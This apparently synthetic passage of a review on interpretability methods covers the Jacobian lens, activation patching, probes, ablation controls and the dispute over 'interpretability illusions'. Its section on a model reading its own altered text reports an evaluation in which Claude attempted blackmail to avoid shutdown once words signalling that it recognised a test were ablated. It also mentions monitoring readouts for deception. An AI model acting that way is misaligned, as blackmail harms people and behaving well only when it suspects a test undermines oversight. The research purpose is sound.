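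Suppose the passage is in Japanese and the table gives K for Japanese and V for Swedish. Mazaheri patched in activations from a run on a Swedish passage with a different table. If the patch transfers the language and the model then looks up Swedish in the original table, the answer should change from K to V. The model couldn't copy V from the Swedish run, because V did not occur there.

Mazaheri compared three patches at layer 39. One replaced the residual stream, another the output of the attention layer, and the third the output of a single attention head. All three moved the name of the new language up the Jacobian lens's ranking by similar amounts, but their effects on the answer were very different:

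| | Residual stream | Attention layer and single head |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of the new language in the readout, in powers of ten | 1.83 | 1.63–1.68 |
| Shift towards the predicted letter | 2.56 | 0.35–0.44 |
| Answers that changed to this letter, out of 80 | 29 | 1 and 0 |

The rises in the readout were within 12 percent of one another, but the shifts in the answer differed by a factor of up to 7.4. Within each patch, the change in the readout correlated only weakly with the change in the answer across trials, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.27.

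The three components overlap, since the head's output is part of the attention layer's output, which is added to the residual stream. Patching the stream replaces everything the earlier layers have added at those positions. Patching the attention layer replaces only one contribution, and the others may still indicate Japanese. The new contribution could therefore be large enough to put "Swedish" high in the readout but too small to change the letter.

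However, replacing more of the contributions didn't help. When Mazaheri patched all 14 attention and MLP outputs from layers 36 to 42 together, the predicted answer appeared only 2.5 percentage points more often than a control rate, and the interval included zero. Patching the stream at layer 42 produced a difference of 42.5 points. The 14 patched outputs may have been inconsistent with one another, or the important content may have entered the stream before layer 36.

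The direction the lens reads did affect the answer. Mazaheri patched the stream at layer 39 again, this time removing the new language's lens direction. This made the predicted answer 11 to 19 percentage points less common, depending on which passages supplied the patches. Removing a random direction, scaled to remove the same amount of activation, made almost no difference. At least half of the patch's effect remained without the lens direction, so other content in the stream must also have contributed. A rise in the readout can therefore indicate a real influence without measuring its size. A monitoring system that treats a tenfold rise in "deception" as equally serious wherever it occurs would make the same mistake as treating these three patches as equally important.

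### A probe for false statements

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared a lens with a probe on Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text. Each prompt contained a falsehood about one of 25 facts. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when the question presupposed it, as in a question about the population of "London, capital of France". It was wrong on only one to four facts when the prompt stated the falsehood in one of four other ways and asked for the truth.

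This gave 29 wrong answers in total. In 25 of them, the Jacobian lens had the right name in its top ten somewhere in layers 19 to 29, so the researchers tried to bring it out. They ablated the lens direction for the false name in those layers and had two people judge the new answers without knowing which direction had been removed:

| Direction removed | Corrected answers, out of 25 | Outputs that changed |
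|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 | 22 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| True name | 0 | 12 |
| Probe for false premises | 0 | 3 |

An automatic check supplied the zeros for the unrelated word and the true name. For the false name, three answers also became worse.

The probe in the last row was trained on 640 prompts about other facts to distinguish true premises from false ones. It was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Davide and Collovà conclude that information a linear probe can decode need not control the model's output. That is true in general, but their experiment is a poor test of it for two reasons.

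The first is that the probe reached 77 percent accuracy at layer 10, but the ablation covered layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was only about 61 percent. A direction that matters at layer 10 may already have had its effect by layer 19.

The second is that the lens direction and the probe direction stand for different things. The lens direction represents a name, such as "London", and removing it makes the model less likely to repeat that name. The probe direction distinguishes a false premise from a true one. If the model uses that distinction, removing the direction should make it accept more falsehoods. The natural test would be to ablate the probe direction at layer 10 on prompts where the model had resisted the falsehood, and count how many falsehoods it then accepts.

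The comparison between two lenses is more informative, because both provide a direction for the same name. The Jacobian lens found the right name in 25 of the 29 wrong answers and the logit lens in 21. But when Davide and Collovà ablated the false name, an automatic check found the right name in 13 of 25 new answers using the Jacobian lens's direction and 12 of 25 using the logit lens's. The Jacobian lens's apparent advantage in reading did not carry over to editing, although that advantage rests on only four cases and could be chance. Similar editing results are plausible because the two lenses become almost identical in later layers.

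### Comparing methods by the edits they allow

An older benchmark made editing the main test of a rendering. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, treated the logit lens, the tuned lens, probes and sparse autoencoders as different ways to turn an activation x into readable features:

z = σ(xD)

Here D contains one direction per feature and σ is a simple function, which is the identity for the lenses. For the logit lens, D is the unembedding matrix and each feature is one token's score. To edit, the researchers set a feature such as "Paris" to a multiple of the largest value in z, turned z back into an activation, and let the model continue. If the feature was labelled correctly, the text should then mention Paris more often. For probes, they added the probe's direction to the activation.

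The experiments used 210 open-ended prompts, on subjects such as travel and poetry, and four older models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. At comparable edit strengths, the logit lens generally worked best for simple topics. Every method's success varied by topic and model, and strong edits often made the text less coherent. Asking for the topic in the prompt gave a better combination of success and coherence than editing the model did.

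The test favours the logit lens because a logit lens edit directly raises the score of a word, and the benchmark then checks whether the text mentions that topic. A method that finds the direction for a more abstract property, such as the assumption that the user is a child, would not have this advantage. Sparse autoencoders are also harder to evaluate because their features need labels. If an edit to a feature labelled "Paris" fails, the feature may have no influence, or it may influence something else and be mislabelled. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' weaker results largely to labelling errors.

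A label can correctly describe what activates a sparse autoencoder feature without predicting how the feature affects the model's output. Nadaf reports that later work by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguishes features that track the model's input from features that drive its output, and found that the two properties rarely occur together. For example, a feature might be active whenever a text mentions a French city but make the model write a comma when someone strengthens it. The label "French cities" would fit the texts that activate this feature, but it would mislead anyone who used it to choose a feature for steering. For that purpose, researchers should choose features by their effect on the output.

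### Matching what is read to what is changed

Many of the disagreements arise because the rendering and the intervention answered different questions:

| Disagreement | What the researchers read | What they changed or scored |
|---|---|---|
| "Spanish" in the readout | The name of the language | A continuation that doesn't depend on the name |
| Function vectors | The answer's first token, without steering | An answer anywhere in the output, with steering |
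| Patches at layer 39 | How high the language ranks | Whether the model chooses another letter |
| Probe for false premises | Whether a premise is false, at layer 10 | Whether the right name appears, after ablation at layers 19 to 29 |

A vector can start a computation many layers before its result becomes readable. Nadaf's function vectors often worked best in the first half of the network, while answers usually became readable with the logit lens only in about the last third. When both the best steering layer and the layer where the answer became readable could be determined, the median gap between them was 12 layers. Reading and steering at the same layer would therefore have missed one or the other.

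The same word can also have different functions in different layers. In one task, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude needed a concept's J-lens vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but only those in late layers to name it. Ablating the vectors only in the earlier layers would have suggested that they don't matter for naming the concept.

When the task, layers and measure match, a rendering can correctly show even the order of a model's steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which requires the intermediate results 21 and 42 before the answer, 49. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the lens readout about 71 percent of the way through the network. 42 followed roughly 8 percentage points later, and 49 ranked first only in the final layers. They then used activation patching and found that the calculation depended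 on each number at the depths where the lens had shown it.

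## When an intervention seems to confirm a rendering but does not test it

An intervention tests a rendering only if the predicted effect could have failed to appear. Sometimes the effect is almost guaranteed because the definition of the direction already implies it. In other cases, the intervention opens a path through the network that the model doesn't normally use, or damages the model in a way that resembles the predicted effect.

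### Raising the score that defines the direction

A J-lens vector v_t comes from averaging how changes in an activation affect the score of token t. Leaving out normalization, a small change δ raises that score by v_t · δ on average. If a researcher steers with the vector itself, so that δ = αv_t, then

average change in the score of t = v_t · (αv_t) = α‖v_t‖²

This is positive for every positive α, and no other small change of the same length raises the average score more. So getting "Rugby" by adding its vector is weak evidence about where the model stores sports.

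Swaps have the same problem. If an activation contains the amounts c_s and c_t of two J-lens vectors, swapping them adds (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s). On average, this raises the score of t relative to that of s by

(c_s − c_t)‖v_t − v_s‖²

which is positive whenever the activation contained more of s. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their definition makes some link between the lens and the model's words expected.

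The formulas hold for small changes and for the average over many texts, so a large change in a particular text can still fail to have the predicted effect. They also don't predict when the word will appear, which makes its timing better evidence than the word itself. When "lightning" was injected into the user's message, Claude wrote the word where it reported an injected thought, and not earlier in its reply.

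The problem is easy to overlook when the direction comes from another method. One sparse autoencoder feature responded strongly to certain scientific texts, and the Jacobian lens rendered it as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Gurnee and colleagues interpreted it as a detector of fabricated content. To confirm this, they suppressed the feature in an artificial scenario, and the number of responses in which Claude called the scenario a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. But a direction that the lens renders this way tends to raise the scores of words like "fake", so suppressing it should make Claude less likely to write them, whatever the feature detects. The texts that activate the feature are better evidence for the interpretation, since they include hoaxes and April Fools' papers.

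### Changing a consequence of the word

Changing a word that the model never writes and looking for a consequence is a more informative test. If a question asks for the capital of France, swapping "France" for "China" should change the answer to Beijing. The definitions of the two countries' vectors don't mention Beijing, so the result depends on what later layers do with the country. Swaps in two-step questions are therefore better evidence than swaps of a named item, although they succeeded less often.

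In his review, Nanda considers two other explanations. The countries and capitals might overlap, as with "spider" and "8", so that swapping the countries also swaps some of the capitals. Or the model might add a general direction for Frenchness to one for capital cities and produce "Paris" without first identifying the country.

A small calculation shows how to test the first. Suppose that all the vectors have length one, that France · Paris and China · Beijing are both 0.4, and that all other products are 0. The activation is three times the France vector. Ignoring anything later layers might look up, the two possible swaps have these effects:

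| Swap | Change in the activation | Rise of "Beijing" relative to "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| France for China | 3 (China − France) | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 |
| Paris for Beijing | 1.2 (Beijing − Paris) | 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 |

If overlap were the whole explanation, swapping the answers should work as well as swapping the countries at the same layer. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers, and it worked considerably better in the middle layers. Nanda considers this evidence against both alternatives. But when he and his co-workers repeated the experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he looked at. The comparison therefore has to be repeated for each model.

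Overlap is an even less likely explanation when the answer a word implies depends on the prompt. In one experiment, Claude saw a series of choices between A and B that ended with A. The prompt said the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked for its next choice as a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the readout contained words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these plans changed the answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. "Switch" means B only because the last choice was A, so a fixed overlap between the vectors for "switch" and "B" can't easily explain the result. Nanda finds this case particularly convincing and sees no good alternative explanation.

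Arithmetic provides a similar test, because the same number should affect the answer differently at different steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one of the intermediate results with 63. Replacing 42 made the answer 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, while replacing 21 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) more likely. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the method doesn't work for every number in the problem.

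In the activation patching that had confirmed the order of these steps, the researchers instead averaged activations for each number over many prompts in which the intermediate result had that value. They then added the difference between two such averages. Nanda gives that result extra weight because it doesn't rely on J-lens directions.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the lens to models that also receive images. It reports that swapping an intermediate concept can redirect answers that require several steps of reasoning, and that the effect generally grows when more directions represent each concept. Using more directions can also change the activation more, so this growth is informative only when compared with the effect of an equally large change for an unrelated concept.

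### When the model reads its own altered text

Even a change in behaviour can result from suppressing words in the output if the model writes a long response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to prevent its shutdown. In 180 runs, it said the situation was a test 71 percent of the time and never attempted blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues then ablated the J-lens vectors for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". With these ablated, Claude mentioned a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The researchers conclude that recognizing the test had contributed to Claude's good behaviour.

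Nanda objects that the ablation may mainly stop the model from producing certain words. A language model's earlier output affects what it generates next, so a response without "this is a test" can continue differently for that reason alone. He still expects a real effect in the same direction, because Claude hadn't attempted blackmail in the original runs even when it didn't mention a test.

There were about 52 such runs. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at a rate of 13 in 180, the chance of seeing none in 52 runs would be about 2 percent. This supports Nanda's expectation, but only weakly, because the runs came from six prompts and those in which Claude happened not to mention a test may differ in other ways. A more direct control would forbid the 28 tokens in the output, leave the activations unchanged and count the blackmail attempts. Tasks with a one-letter answer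 avoid the problem.

### Patching through a silent unit

An intervention can also succeed along a direction that plays no part in the model's ordinary computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that stores its input x in three hidden units as (x, 0, x). The first unit has no effect on the output, which is twice the second unit plus the third. Because the second unit is always 0, the output always equals the third unit, x.

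Suppose that a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in the activation for x = 3 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations differ along v by 3/√2 − 1/√2 = √2, so the patch adds √2 v = (1, 1, 0):

| Patched direction | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
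| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The last patch works as well as patching the third unit. It takes the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and writes half of it into the second unit, which affects the output. The resulting activation is (2, 1, 1), which no input to the network produces.

Other tests would mislead the researcher too. The product h·v is x/√2, so it changes with the input, and the input can be calculated exactly from it. Ablating v turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0, as it would for an input of 0.

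Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. They used texts in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands a bottle of milk to someone. GPT-2 completes them with "Mary", the name that appears only once. According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which position holds the repeated name, and later heads use this signal to find the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. But an optimizer found a direction in that MLP, and patching along it from a sentence with the names in reverse order pushed GPT-2 towards "John".

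The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation can't affect anything. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions and patched along the rest. They measured how far each patch reduced the difference between the scores for the right and the wrong name:

| What they patched | Reduction | Answers that flipped |
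|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| The same direction without the ineffective part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |

Patching the whole MLP replaces its activation with one that another sentence produces, and this slightly favoured the right name. Patching along the optimized direction had its effect by combining parts of two activations that don't normally occur together.

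Makelov and colleagues also show that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the model's weights. This could explain why other researchers could change facts by editing layers that didn't seem to store them. If editing a layer makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, that doesn't show that the layer had stored the tower's location.

A J-lens vector avoids half of this problem. It can't contain the first unit of the example network, because changing that unit never changes the output. But the gradient of the output is (0, 2, 1), which includes the silent second unit. Patching along this direction gives (1, 0.8, 1.4) and raises the output by 2, to 3. The second unit accounts for 1.6 of that increase.

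### What remains disputed

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They developed the search method that found the direction in GPT-2. Their main argument is that the third unit of the example network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct answer, also fails when the ineffective part is removed. Only the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) of that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), affects the output, and a patch along this part achieves a fifth of the original effect.

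That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Patching a one-dimensional subspace normally uses a vector of length one, which changes the result:

| Direction | Output with the whole direction | Effective part, not rescaled | Effective part, rescaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |

With rescaling, the third unit passes the test, but so does the supposedly illusory direction. The test doesn't single out the third unit in this network, whichever convention one uses.

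Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction is artificial in their example. Rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer makes (1, 1, 0)/√2 the unit that carries the number, without changing the network's output. They argue that GPT-2 is different because a similar rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. The MLP could also contain two subspaces that both represent the order of the names and normally cancel each other out, but they consider it implausible that this happens in every MLP where such a direction exists. Wu and colleagues think a well-supported case would be an interesting discovery about how the network represents information.

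The two groups also disagree about how much the GPT-2 experiment shows. Wu and colleagues regard a patch that flips 4 percent of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that the score difference can halve when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, a negligible change. In this experiment, though, GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and reducing the score difference by 47 percent lowers these odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share the task, so one component can matter without flipping the answer on its own.

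Another criticism is that, in the experiments on facts, the researchers tested each direction on the same single pair of facts the optimizer had used to find it. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting a direction on many examples and testing it on others. Their own search in GPT-2 gave nearly the same results, flipping 70 percent of answers in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP, so the two groups disagree more about interpretation than about data.

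### Telling an effect from damage

A strong intervention can give a model activations unlike any it normally produces. The model may then repeat itself, write vaguely or make mistakes. If a researcher predicts that removing a concept will make the model worse at a task, any change that does enough damage will seem to confirm the prediction.

The simplest control is to intervene on a random direction, but the change to the activation must be the same size as in the original intervention. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.014 with any given activation, so ablating it removes almost nothing. Even a random change of the right size is a weak control, because only about 1.4 percent of its length typically lies along any particular direction the model uses.

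Directions taken from the model itself make a stricter control. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, Claude described its stream of consciousness in much more mechanical language. Other changes of the same size, at the same layers and positions, left the language close to normal. The wider set of controls included directions from Claude's activations on unrelated text and from sparse autoencoder features.

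Ablating a direction for a different concept tests whether the effect is specific. In one task, Claude read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name a country that the text did not describe. Ablating the "France" direction in the earlier middle layers made it wrongly name France about five times as often. The researchers had kept only items on which Claude did well, so almost any disturbance could have made the results look worse. They therefore suppressed another concept of the same kind by an equal amount, which increased the errors only slightly.

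These controls also provide a baseline for the score, which is often not zero. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1 percent of middle-layer attention heads that seemed most specialized in passing J-space content between positions. At the most affected layers, 67 percent of the top 25 words in the readout remained. When they switched off the same number of random heads from the same layers, 86 percent remained. The loss specific to the selected heads is therefore 19 percentage points, rather than the full 33.

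The same correction matters for an experiment in which they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when interrupted. On a test with hidden instructions to deceive users, the training lowered the model's deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating 63 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.23. But the same ablation also raised the original model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48. If the two effects add, only 0.08 of the 0.18 increase is specific to the trained model. On a second test, about honesty after fabricating a software bug, the ablation left the original model's score at 0.25 and raised the trained model's from 0.07 to 0.22. Both tests score written responses, so Nanda's objection to the blackmail experiment applies here too.

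A swap's success rate should be compared with how often the predicted answer appears after an equally large swap that shouldn't produce it. If damage from the swap made a model choose randomly among 4, 6 and 8 legs, swapping "spider" for "ant" would seem to succeed a third of the time. When Gurnee and colleagues applied one swap to several kinds of question in Claude, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Damage doesn't appear to explain the failures, because Claude usually still gave the original answer after a failed swap.

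The comparison for a fitted direction also has to repeat the fitting. Eftekharizadeh did this by scrambling the labels, and the resulting direction reproduced most of the effect. That control would probably not expose the problem with the direction in GPT-2's MLP, because the ineffective part of that direction does vary with the order of the names. Patching the whole MLP is the better check there.
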